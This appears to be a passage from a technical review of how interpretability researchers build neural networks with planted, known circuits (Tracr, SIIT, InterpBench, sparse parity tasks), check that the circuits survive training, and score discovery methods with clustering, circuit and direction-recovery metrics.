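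Compression reduces the number of dimensions and creates some superposition, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that components which were entirely zero stay in the model. They trained new transformers from scratch and used the compiled ones only as a specification.

### Training a new network to carry the circuit

A network trained only on the program's inputs and outputs might compute the same answers in another way, so it must also respond as the program would when someone changes an intermediate value. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that runs the network on one input (the base) and replaces some of its activations with those from another input (the source).

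Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, explain the idea with a program that adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. Suppose the base input is 2, 3 and 4, and the source input is 10, 20 and 30. Replacing the first sum in the base with the one from the source gives 30 + 4 = 34, which is not the answer to either input. If a network has a component that holds the first sum, replacing that component's activations with those from the source should also make the network output 34. A network that adds all three numbers in one step would have no such component, although its ordinary answers would be just as good.

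Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this test as a training objective. The builder decides in advance which components of the network stand for which variables of the program. For a base b, a source s and a program variable V, the loss is

L_IIT = Loss(program's output on b with V taken from s, network's output on b with the components for V taken from s)

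Gupta and colleagues add a behaviour loss, which is the ordinary training loss with nothing swapped:

L_behaviour = Loss(correct answer for b, network's output on b)

IIT never swaps components that the builder has not assigned to a variable, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three nodes that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of them. If that node computes 3x + 2, the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds all three, its answers are always right because the two extra terms cancel. The network also passes every test in IIT, because swapping the main node gives the same output as the program would. But if the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping only the node that computes x changes the output from 5 to 9. A discovery method that intervened on this node would correctly conclude that it affects the output, but this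 conclusion would count as an error under the answer key.

Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) closes this gap with one more term. For a component U that stands for nothing in the program,

L_strict = Loss(correct answer for b, network's output on b with U taken from s)

This loss is low only if the answer stays correct when U's activations come from another input.

In the original version, each training step swaps one unassigned component. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that a network could get around this with backup behaviour. Two spare heads might both do the same job as a component of the circuit, and a later MLP could ignore whichever head's output differed from the rest. So they gave each unassigned component a 50% chance of being swapped, so that several change at once. Choosing a random subset is also better than always swapping all of them, because nodes that compute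 x and −x would still cancel if both values came from the same source.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the optimisation. Gupta and colleagues had updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, because a single update on the sum of the losses had worked less well. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found that the single update worked if Adam gave less weight to past gradients, which avoids moving back and forth between three different objectives. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for most of the models they added later.

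The InterpBench collection consists of transformers trained this way. Gupta and colleagues compiled each program with Tracr and used the compiled model as the specification for a new transformer with the same number of layers. They gave the new transformer up to four attention heads per layer, compared with the usual one or two in Tracr's models, so that some would be spare. They matched each MLP in the compiled model to the new transformer's MLP in the same layer, and each head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. Training took about one to eight hours per model on a single GPU. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed every swap test on held-out data, for both assigned and spare components.

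### Evidence that the circuit survives training

Gupta and colleagues checked the finished models by swapping each component's activations with those from another input and counting how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 main tasks, swapping any component of the circuit changed nearly every output. Swapping a spare component changed at most 9% of outputs in the frac_prevs model, 4% in a model that extracts unique tokens, and 1% in the others. Spare components often had large effects in networks trained with IIT alone, so the strict loss does reduce their influence.

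The ground-truth circuit isn't perfect even by this measure. In a model that returns its input unchanged, at least one component labeled as part of the circuit had no measurable effect. A method that correctly left out that component would still receive a lower score.

The result also depends on how the components are removed. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one component's activations with their average, the spare components again had almost no effect. When they set the activations to zero instead, some spare components had a large effect. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the typical spare component changed 75% of outputs.

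The likely reason is that the strict loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant. Replacing that constant with the component's output on another input, or with its average output, changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes something the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

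Removing all the spare components together is a more demanding test. Of the 16 tasks, 14 are classification tasks, in which the network chooses from a fixed set of answers, and two are regression tasks, in which it outputs a number. With every spare component set to its average, accuracy stayed above 90% on seven of the classification tasks and fell to between 63% and 89% on the other seven. On the bracket task, a regression task, it was 53%.

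On frac_prevs, the other regression task, accuracy was zero when Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%, but that tolerance is wide when every correct answer lies between 0 and 1. They point out that replacing many activations at once can put any network in a state that never occurs in normal use. But faithfulness scores rely on this kind of replacement, so even the planted circuit can get a poor score.

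The swap test is also less informative for programs that are simple chains. In frac_prevs, only is_x depends on the tokens, so taking is_x from the source gives the source's answer. Passing the test therefore shows that everything the answer depends on goes through the MLP, but not that the MLP computes is_x in particular. The addition example is more informative because its correct output after a swap differs from the answers to both inputs.

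Gupta and colleagues also constrained each attention head only as a whole. A head uses separate matrices to determine where to attend and what to copy, and SIIT does not specify how the computation is divided between them. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored discovery methods only on whole heads.

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the 17 models then available and concluded that some did not work as intended and others had memorised the answers. They considered five of the models the most robust, including frac_prevs.

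### How natural the weights are

The trained models are much closer to ordinary transformers than the compiled ones are. Gupta and colleagues trained several versions of the frac_prevs model with the same architecture and compared histograms of their weights, using a measure of divergence that is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained transformer was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the SIIT model.

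They also ran ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which removes connections that make little difference to the output, on all three kinds of model at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they replaced the outputs of the components that ACDC had rejected with their averages and measured the model's accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracies of the SIIT models had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained models, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models. ACDC also tended to find the circuit more easily in the Tracr models.

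Plain IIT came slightly closer to ordinary training than SIIT on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. This might mean the strict loss makes networks a little less natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a claim.

The networks have natural-looking weights but still differ from ordinary trained networks in other ways. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until the models made no errors. This could put gradient-based discovery methods at a disadvantage that they would not have on a language model. The networks also inherit Tracr's architecture, which has no layer normalisation. Tan and colleagues explain that, without it, a component's effect on a later component's input is exactly linear. In ordinary transformers, that effect also depends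 on a rescaling that changes with the input.

### What the collection contains

InterpBench has 86 models, of which 85 implement RASP programs. GPT-4 helped write 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a larger collection. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam keywords, and classifying tokens by how often they occur. But many of the TracrBench programs just apply a function such as a square root or a sine to each number in a list.

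Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, counted the components in 84 of the circuits. Each circuit has between one and ten components, with an average of 1.94. Together they contain 120 MLPs and only 43 attention heads, so at least 41 of the circuits have no attention heads. These circuits never move information between positions, and they have little structure to discover.

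The remaining model performs indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Gupta and colleagues trained a network with six layers and four heads per layer to implement a simplified version of that circuit. One part detects the repeated name, another passes it on to be suppressed, and a third raises the probability of the other names. Each part corresponds to a whole layer, so the known circuit is coarser than those in the RASP models.

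The model's planted circuit is more clearly separated from the rest of its network than the circuit researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small. In the trained network, swapping a component of the circuit changed between 48% and 100% of outputs, while swapping any other component changed at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 small itself, swapping a component of the published circuit changed an average of 2.8% of outputs, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. Gupta and colleagues excluded the MLP in GPT-2's first layer from this comparison. It affected nearly every output, but the original study of the circuit had not examined it. A discovery method that disagreed with the published circuit might therefore be right.

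The need to write many RASP programs has been an obstacle to building larger collections. RASP is unlike ordinary programming languages, and an algorithm that takes one line of Python can be awkward to express in it. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore chose 121 algorithms and asked a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each.

They checked that each program ran without errors, gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs, passed Tracr's validator, and compiled to weights. They then checked that the compiled transformer gave the right output on the same inputs. Only 49 programs were correct, so they wrote the rest by hand.

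In a separate test on 101 of the algorithms, the best model got 57 right with five attempts at each, although it wrote 96% of them correctly in Python. It succeeded mostly on easy programs. The models were from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the task to get easier as models improved, so writing programs is probably less of an obstacle now.

Most TracrBench programs have three to ten RASP operations, but a few have many more, up to 43. The largest compiled transformers have 2.7 million parameters. Other researchers have generated far more programs by combining basic operations at random, to train networks that translate weights back into RASP. According to Thurnherr and Scheurer, the models built from these random programs are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms.

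SIIT does not produce a usable network for every program. Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench, and only eight passed their check. A collection built this way may therefore favour programs that are easy to train into a network, and a method could score better on it than on an unselected set.

Several programs can also solve the same task, so researchers can test whether a method responds to the mechanism or only to the behaviour. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate.

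They then computed a score between 0 and 1 that is high if the internal activations of two networks are too similar to tell apart. Networks trained on the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program. This is further evidence that the training transfers some of the program's method, not just its answers.

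### Planting several mechanisms in one network

Each of these models implements only one small program, but an unsupervised method is supposed to return a list of mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues also did not test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench, because models this small have too few features for the results to mean much. One can get a longer list of planted mechanisms by counting each step of a program as a separate mechanism or by training several programs into one network.

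Khan and colleagues traced each of the 163 components back to the RASP variable it computes, wrote a short description of its job, and assigned it one of five roles. In frac_prevs, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" and the head an "aggregator". They created these labels as the correct answers for a test of whether language-model agents can explain components, and they give the agents the circuit in advance. Researchers could also use the labels to check whether an unsupervised method separates the components correctly.

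But with fewer than two components per circuit on average, most of these lists would be very short. The steps of a program also normally run on every input, so methods that rely on different inputs using different parts of the network could not separate them, however well those methods performed elsewhere.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried the other approach. They designed four tasks: checking whether brackets are balanced, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing tokens that repeat the one before, and removing tokens that have appeared anywhere earlier. They first trained each task into a separate transformer to check that a transformer could learn the circuit. They then trained several circuits into a single transformer, with separate attention heads for each task but shared MLPs. They hoped the shared MLPs would contain polysemantic neurons, which respond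 to several unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do.

To combine the tasks, they started each input with a token that identifies the task and assigned a spare attention head to read it. This complicated the swaps. If the base is a string of letters and the source comes from a bracket task, swapping the task token can leave the network with an instruction to check the brackets in a string of letters. They therefore replaced any token that does not belong to the new task with a random one that does.

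The result is close to what a test of unsupervised discovery needs, because the builder knows how many tasks there are and which inputs use each one. But the task token directly identifies the task, which is the same weakness the control bits have in sparse parity. The answer key covers only whole components, so it shows that two tasks use the same MLP but not whether they use the same neurons in it. Testing a method that splits up the weights requires that detail. The model also has only four tasks.

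Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time before they could check whether the shared MLPs had polysemantic neurons, or train sparse autoencoders on the models. They also did not know how they would tell, if an autoencoder failed to find the planted tasks, whether the autoencoder was at fault or SIIT had not planted the tasks as intended.

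## Checking that the network contains what was planted

When a discovery method fails to find a planted skill, the method may have missed it, or the network may have no separate mechanism for it. Planting skills through the training data leaves both possibilities open, so a correct description of the network can lower a method's score. High accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, since the networks that Sun and Toneva trained on six different programs all solved the same task.

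### Skills that share neurons

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark ran into this problem with compositional sparse parity. They planted six three-bit skills in two groups. The network had to learn skills 1 to 3 and their nine-bit composite, as well as skills 4 to 6 and their composite. The groups had no task bits in common, so the network could have used separate neurons for each group.

The researchers tried to cut the network down to the first group. They removed each hidden neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the first composite changed, and then permanently deleted neurons, starting with those that mattered least. They then retrained the network for 1,000 steps, which is too few to learn a composite from scratch, so any recovery suggests that part of the mechanism had survived. They deleted as many neurons as they could while retraining still brought the first composite back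 to 98% accuracy. Brief retraining often restored some of the second composite too, which should not have happened if the groups had used separate neurons.

The result varied a lot across five seeds and five widths. Some networks permanently lost the second composite, while in others it remained recoverable. In a network that the researchers examined neuron by neuron, some neurons strongly affected most of the skills, including skills from different groups.

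Two networks trained on the same data may therefore need different answer keys. A method that assigns whole neurons to mechanisms could correctly merge the two groups in one network and separate them in another. But two mechanisms that share neurons don't necessarily perform the same computation, because they can use different combinations of those neurons. A method that splits up the weights might correctly list both. The pruning procedure was also simple, and Michaud and colleagues can't rule out that a better one would have separated the skills.

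They did make the network easier to prune by training it further on the first composite, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. Afterwards they could delete more neurons, but they could not recover the second composite at any level of pruning. This does not fix a testbed, because it erases half of the planted skills.

### Compositions that the network can bypass

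Hierarchical sparse parity has a related problem. The builder intends the network to compute a parent's answer and reuse it for the child. But in a two-level tree of two-bit parities, the child's answer depends on at most four bits, so a network can also learn it directly from those bits. That would explain why Minniti and colleagues' networks learned most children before their parents when child questions were five times as frequent as parent questions, but none when they were 1.1 times as frequent.

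They then tried to predict the network's loss during training from the list of functions it had learned so far. One version treated each child as a function learned directly, while the other counted a child as available only once the network had also learned its parent. At a ratio of 5, the median error over the first 4,000 steps was 0.070 bits for the direct version and 0.136 bits for the version that required the parent. This favours the view that the network learned a shortcut to the child that doesn't depend on the parent.

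At a ratio of 1.1 the two predictions were identical, as they must be if every parent comes first. The parent-first networks are therefore equally consistent with the planted composition and with direct learning. A parent might come first because a two-bit parity is easier. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 nodes, each extra level added about 14% to the learning time after allowing for frequency, but Minniti and colleagues say this does not show that the network reuses the parents' results.

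### The compressed-computation dispute

A builder may also infer a mechanism from a low loss. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wanted a network that performs more computations than it has neurons, to test a method that splits up a network's weights. Their network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero each time, and must return x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each number x_i. A fixed random matrix W_E maps the numbers into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, and the transpose of W_E maps the sum back to 100 numbers.

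The simplest solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than that, so it seemed to compute all 100 functions by sharing neurons. The builders suspected that its solution depended less on the inputs being sparse than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. Their method returned components for all 100 inputs, as they had hoped. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), who reused the network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, were at first unsure whether the output weights should be split into one mechanism per function or treated as a single mechanism.

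Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to an accident of the design. The 100 random directions in the residual stream overlap slightly, so each input leaks into the outputs for the others before the neurons do anything. If M is the matrix of these small errors, the stream alone delivers x − Mx. The neurons then have to supply

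ReLU(x) + Mx

and the second term gives them something useful to do besides computing ReLUs.

To test this, the researchers trained a plain one-layer network on that target and chose M themselves. With M set to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the simplest solution, whose loss is 0.0833 per feature. (Ignoring a function adds 1/6 to the loss on average when its input is active, and the simplest solution ignores half of the functions.) With random entries in M, the advantage returned, and it grew with the size of the entries up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. To check whether M only helped training find a good solution that would work without it, they took a network trained with M and continued its training with M removed. Its loss went straight back to that of the simplest solution.

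They put "probably" in their title because they could not fully reverse-engineer the network. Weights they derived from M alone beat the simplest solution over a range of sizes of M, but did not match the trained network. Even so, the 100 components are no longer good evidence that the decomposition method can handle computation in superposition, since the network was probably not doing any. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the case to argue that comparing a network's loss with a baseline is not enough without also checking the mechanism.

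Stefan Heimersheim, who helped build the original model, also co-wrote this critique and an attempt to repair the testbed. In that attempt, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the connection that caused the leak and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, which discourages the network from ignoring half of the functions. With squared error, networks from ten seeds all learned about half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power, they learned all 100 about equally well, and the best baseline without sharing had about 26 times their loss. Other exponents from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect. The mechanism depended on how the researchers measured error, even though the inputs, correct answers and architecture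 stayed the same.

### One network with many valid circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria for identifying a network's mechanism pick out a single one. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their first example computes XOR, the parity of two bits, and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

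The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. XOR allows many readings because different sets of gates can compute it, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

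The researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. This did not single out one algorithm, because they found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

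These counts don't measure how different the circuits are, since two that differ by one idle connection count separately. The circuit test is also lenient because it doesn't check whether the deleted parts mattered. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving out each part, which is roughly what the strict loss in SIIT enforces. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

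Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. If this holds for parities, a network with more planted skills has fewer rival circuits, but its skills are also more likely to share neurons.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that works. The builder of a testbed needs a stricter standard, because they have to mark some explanations as wrong.

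### Checks to run before scoring a method

Measuring the loss on each skill separately is the check that takes the least work. The network fails if the loss on any skill is still on its starting plateau, or has stopped at an intermediate level because the network learned only part of the skill. The builder should run the check on the exact network that the discovery method will receive, because checkpoints can differ. In the run of Minniti and colleagues with 32 composed tasks, the network had all 32 exactly right at its best checkpoint and only 28 at the last one. Accuracy can mislead when one answer is more common, as it is with NAND. A low loss shows that the network has a skill, but not how the network computes it.

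Selective ablation is a first test for separate mechanisms. The builder removes one part of the network at a time and measures every skill after each removal. The table below uses invented figures to show the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for three parities that the intact network gets entirely right. A fall of 50 points means the network is guessing.

| | Part A removed | Part B removed | Part C removed | Part D removed |
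|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill 2 | 0 | 49 | 46 | 0 |
| Skill 3 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

Skill 1 has a part to itself. Skills 2 and 3 both need part C, so a key that lists them as fully separate would be wrong at the level of whole parts. Part D may be idle, or it may be a backup that matters only when another part is missing.

Removing parts one at a time can't distinguish these cases, and it can also make unnecessary parts look necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a counterexample with three hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is always x. For inputs between 0 and 1, removing any one neuron changes the output to 0 or 2x, so all three look necessary. But the first two cancel, so removing both leaves the output correct. The builder should therefore also remove parts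 in groups.

The results can also depend on the form of ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that, in pretrained language models, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A table can't serve as an answer key if it changes this much with the form of ablation.

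For composite skills, the table should include a part that only the composite needs. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logic proofs, some of which use one rule and some a combination. In a network with most of its weights fixed at zero, they removed the components that were in a combination's circuit but not in the circuits for its individual rules. Accuracy fell on the combinations but was largely preserved on the individual rules. A network that had learned each combination as an unrelated task might also pass this test, so the builder should also remove the parts for a single rule and check whether the combination fails.

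Interchange interventions test reuse more directly. Suppose the answer to a composite is the parity of the results of skills 1 and 2. If those results are 1 and 0 on the base input, the correct answer is 1. If some part of the network holds the result for skill 1, replacing its activations with those from an input where skill 1 gives 0 should change the answer to 0. The check fails if the answer stays the same or becomes unpredictable. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a similar test on their repaired model, in which each function uses five to seven of the 50 neurons. For every pair of inputs that used equal numbers of neurons, they moved the first input's activations onto the second input's neurons. The strongest output was always the one for the second input.

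This check is much weaker if the builder searches for a place where it succeeds, as the 159 perfect mappings in the XOR network show. A better approach is to choose the location beforehand or to run the same search on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this comparison with a random network for interpretability methods in general. If the random network passes too, the result is not evidence about what training did.

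The builder should repeat all of these checks over several seeds and widths. The repaired model's error was spread almost equally over the functions in every run. The entanglement in compositional sparse parity varied between runs, so the builder needs a separate answer key for each of those networks. If they shared one key, a method's average score would mix the method's mistakes with mismatches between the key and the networks.

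The last check is a search for rival circuits. In a very small network, the builder can try every possible circuit. In a larger one, the builder can search for a second circuit while penalising overlap with the first, as in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). The overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. If two faithful circuits overlap very little, methods that find one will score worse against a key that lists only the other.

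However, rival circuits may reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on words of similar frequency. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, circuits obtained through different analytic choices were not interchangeable. A builder who finds rivals should therefore test each circuit on the inputs that produced the others. If the circuits are interchangeable, the key can accept any of them.

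### The checks are interpretability methods too

Many discovery methods also use ablation and interchange interventions, so checking the network with these tools risks circularity. If a builder zeroes neurons to establish the correct answers and then scores a method that also zeroes neurons, a high score may only show that both procedures produce the same errors.

Checking for a planted mechanism is easier than discovering one, because the builder has one specific claim to test and knows which bits should matter. The network may also be small enough to test on every possible input. The network with two groups of skills, for example, has 18 task bits, which gives 262,144 inputs for each setting of the control bits. The builder can also use a form of intervention that the discovery method doesn't.

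Bayat Makou and colleagues used checks like these because they worried that their tests might be unable to detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "ignore the prompt and answer from memory". Before extracting any circuits, they used direct ablations to confirm that the rules relied on different components in six of the trained models. Their procedure then found the difference in those models. Both the ablations and the procedure intervene on components, so they aren't fully independent, but the procedure had a real chance of failing.

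Fixing the weights by construction, as Tracr does, avoids part of the problem because nobody has to run an ablation to learn what the network computes. However, the resulting networks are less realistic. SIIT recovers some of that realism, but the builder then needs interventions again to confirm that the circuit is there. Known weights also don't guarantee a unique circuit. In the three-neuron counterexample, every weight is known, yet the first and third neurons each give the right output on their own for inputs between 0 and 1. Their outputs would differ for inputs below zero, so the correct circuit depends on the range of inputs as well as the weights.

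Handwritten networks may not always be much less realistic than trained ones. Once Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim understood their trained network, they wrote similar ones by hand, choosing which neurons each function would use and fitting only three numbers. The best had about 1.12 times the trained network's loss. A builder could test a method on both kinds of network, and a method that succeeded only on the handwritten one would probably be relying on that network's regularity. So far this is possible only for a single layer that computes ReLUs, and even there the exact values of the trained weights remain partly unexplained.

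## Scoring a method's output against the planted answer

The checks in the previous section give the builder an answer key that fits the finished network. The builder can then compare a discovery method's output with that key. The right score depends on whether the method returns groups of samples, a set of edges, or a list of directions or weight pieces. Faithfulness is often used instead of such scores, but it measures performance rather than how well the method recovered the planted answer.

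### Groups of samples

Suppose a testbed has 12 samples. Six need skill A, four need skill B and two need skill C. A method returns three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Skill B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Skill C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The method has split A in two and merged C into B. The cluster numbers are arbitrary, so we must either work out which cluster belongs to which skill before scoring or use a score that doesn't depend on that matching.

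Purity labels each cluster with its most common skill and counts the samples that fit the label. If n_ij is the number of samples of skill i in cluster j, and n is the total,

purity = (1/n) · Σ_j max_i n_ij = (3 + 3 + 4) / 12 = 0.83

Splitting A doesn't lower purity, because both halves contain only A. Losing C lowers it by only two samples out of 12, although no cluster represents C any more. The 0.83 alone gives no reason to suspect that one of the three skills is missing. Purity also never falls when a method divides its clusters further, and it reaches 1 if every sample has its own cluster. Chance alone gives a fairly high purity, averaging 0.59 when the skill labels are shuffled among these 12 samples and the clusters are kept the same.

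*How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) defines purity the other way round, by finding the best cluster for each skill, which gives (3 + 4 + 2)/12 = 0.75 here. This version penalises the split and ignores the merge, so a method could score 1 by putting everything in one cluster. *Normalised Clustering Accuracy* (Gagolewski, 2022) gives both formulas and notes that both are called purity. Anyone who reports purity should therefore state which formula they used.

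One-to-one matching allows each cluster to represent only one skill. It looks for the pairing that covers the most samples:

matching accuracy = (1/n) · max_σ Σ_i n_iσ(i)

where σ assigns a different cluster to each skill. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying them all. In the example, A gets cluster 1 and B gets cluster 3. That leaves C with cluster 2, which contains none of its samples. The pairing places 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 of the 12 samples, for a score of 0.58, and it recovers no cluster for C. If there are more skills than clusters, or the reverse, one can add empty clusters or skills to make up the difference.

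The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids pairing altogether by looking at pairs of samples. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, set out the calculation. The 12 samples form 66 pairs:

- 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 pairs share a skill
- 3 + 3 + 15 = 21 pairs share a cluster
- 3 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 13 pairs share both

If the clusters had nothing to do with the skills, one would expect 22 × 21 / 66 = 7 pairs to share both. The ARI compares the excess over chance with the largest possible excess, taking the average of 22 and 21 as the maximum:

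ARI = (13 − 7) / (21.5 − 7) = 0.41

A value of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. The unadjusted Rand index, which is the share of pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both, would be 49/66 = 0.74. Of those 49 pairs, 36 are apart in both groupings, and that kind of agreement is easy to achieve.

Another common score, normalised mutual information (NMI), measures how much knowing a sample's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its skill. Here the reduction is exactly 1 bit, because the cluster shows only whether the skill is A. Dividing by the average entropy of the two groupings, 1.48 bits, gives 0.68. Shuffled labels would still give a reduction of 0.33 bits on average. The adjusted version (AMI) subtracts this from both the reduction and the average entropy, which gives 0.58.

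So the same clustering scores anywhere from 0.41 to 0.83. Fränti finds such numbers hard to interpret, citing a clustering that misplaced 18 of 100 clusters and still had an NMI of 0.96, and recommends counting the groups that have no counterpart instead. In the 12-sample case, one skill (C) has no matching cluster and one cluster has no matching skill. This count is cruder than the ARI but much easier to act on.

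A few comparisons don't measure recovery. When Michaud and colleagues ran QDG, their gradient clustering method, on sparse parity, they compared the average similarity of gradients within skills with that between skills. They also compared the distribution of cluster sizes with the distribution of skill frequencies, but these can match even when the clusters have the wrong members.

### Circuits

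For a circuit, the key is a list of edges. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, of which 20 belong to the planted circuit. A method flags 40 edges, and 18 of them are right. Then

recall = 18/20 = 90%

false-positive rate = 22/980 = 2.2%

precision = 18/40 = 45%

More than half of the edges in the returned circuit are wrong, even though the first two numbers look excellent. The false-positive rate is low only because it divides the 22 mistakes by all 980 edges outside the circuit. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because the method scores 97.6% and a method that flagged nothing would score 98%.

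Most circuit methods rank the edges and keep those above some threshold. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. Joining the single point in the example to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.94.

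Gupta and colleagues used this area to compare methods on InterpBench. They varied the threshold for ACDC and, for a method that learns which parts to keep, the strength of the penalty on keeping them. They also ran significance tests across the 16 main networks, which matters because one method can beat another on a few tasks by luck. Using the ROC area avoids choosing a threshold for each method. But anyone who applies a method to a new network has to choose one, so precision and recall at a threshold fixed in advance should be reported with the area.

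Ties in the ranking can distort any of these scores. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-ranked attention heads in two networks, using the same measure of overlap as in the search for rival circuits. The overlap was 0.67 when they broke ties by list order and 0.03 when they broke them at random. Breaking ties by list order could also inflate a method's score on a planted circuit if the true edges came early in the list.

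Overlap scores also need a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted groups of connections from the same network, the groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. With 75% of the network's weights at zero, random sets of the same size overlapped almost as much, by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report the tie-breaking rule and the random baseline along with the score.

### Directions and weight pieces

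Methods that return directions need a score that gives credit for being close. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Korznikov and colleagues score each planted direction f_i by its best match among the learned directions w_j:

recovery(f_i) = max_j cos(f_i, w_j)

The mean best cosine similarity takes each planted direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, then averages these values. It has the same weakness as purity, because several planted directions can have the same learned direction as their best match. A learned direction halfway between two perpendicular planted ones has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and counts for both. Extra directions don't lower the score either, so a method could return every planted direction along with thousands of meaningless ones and score 1.

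The one-to-one version pairs each planted direction with a different learned one, chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses this version, ignoring the sign of the cosine. Its autoencoders have 4,096 directions and its synthetic data have 16,384 features, so the average covers at most a quarter of the features, and an autoencoder can get a perfect score while missing the rest. Dividing the total similarity by the number of planted features instead would make missing features lower the score.

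The same paper also checks whether each learned direction is active on the right samples, since a direction can point the right way but be active on the wrong ones. It measures this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The circuit above would have an F1 score of 0.60.

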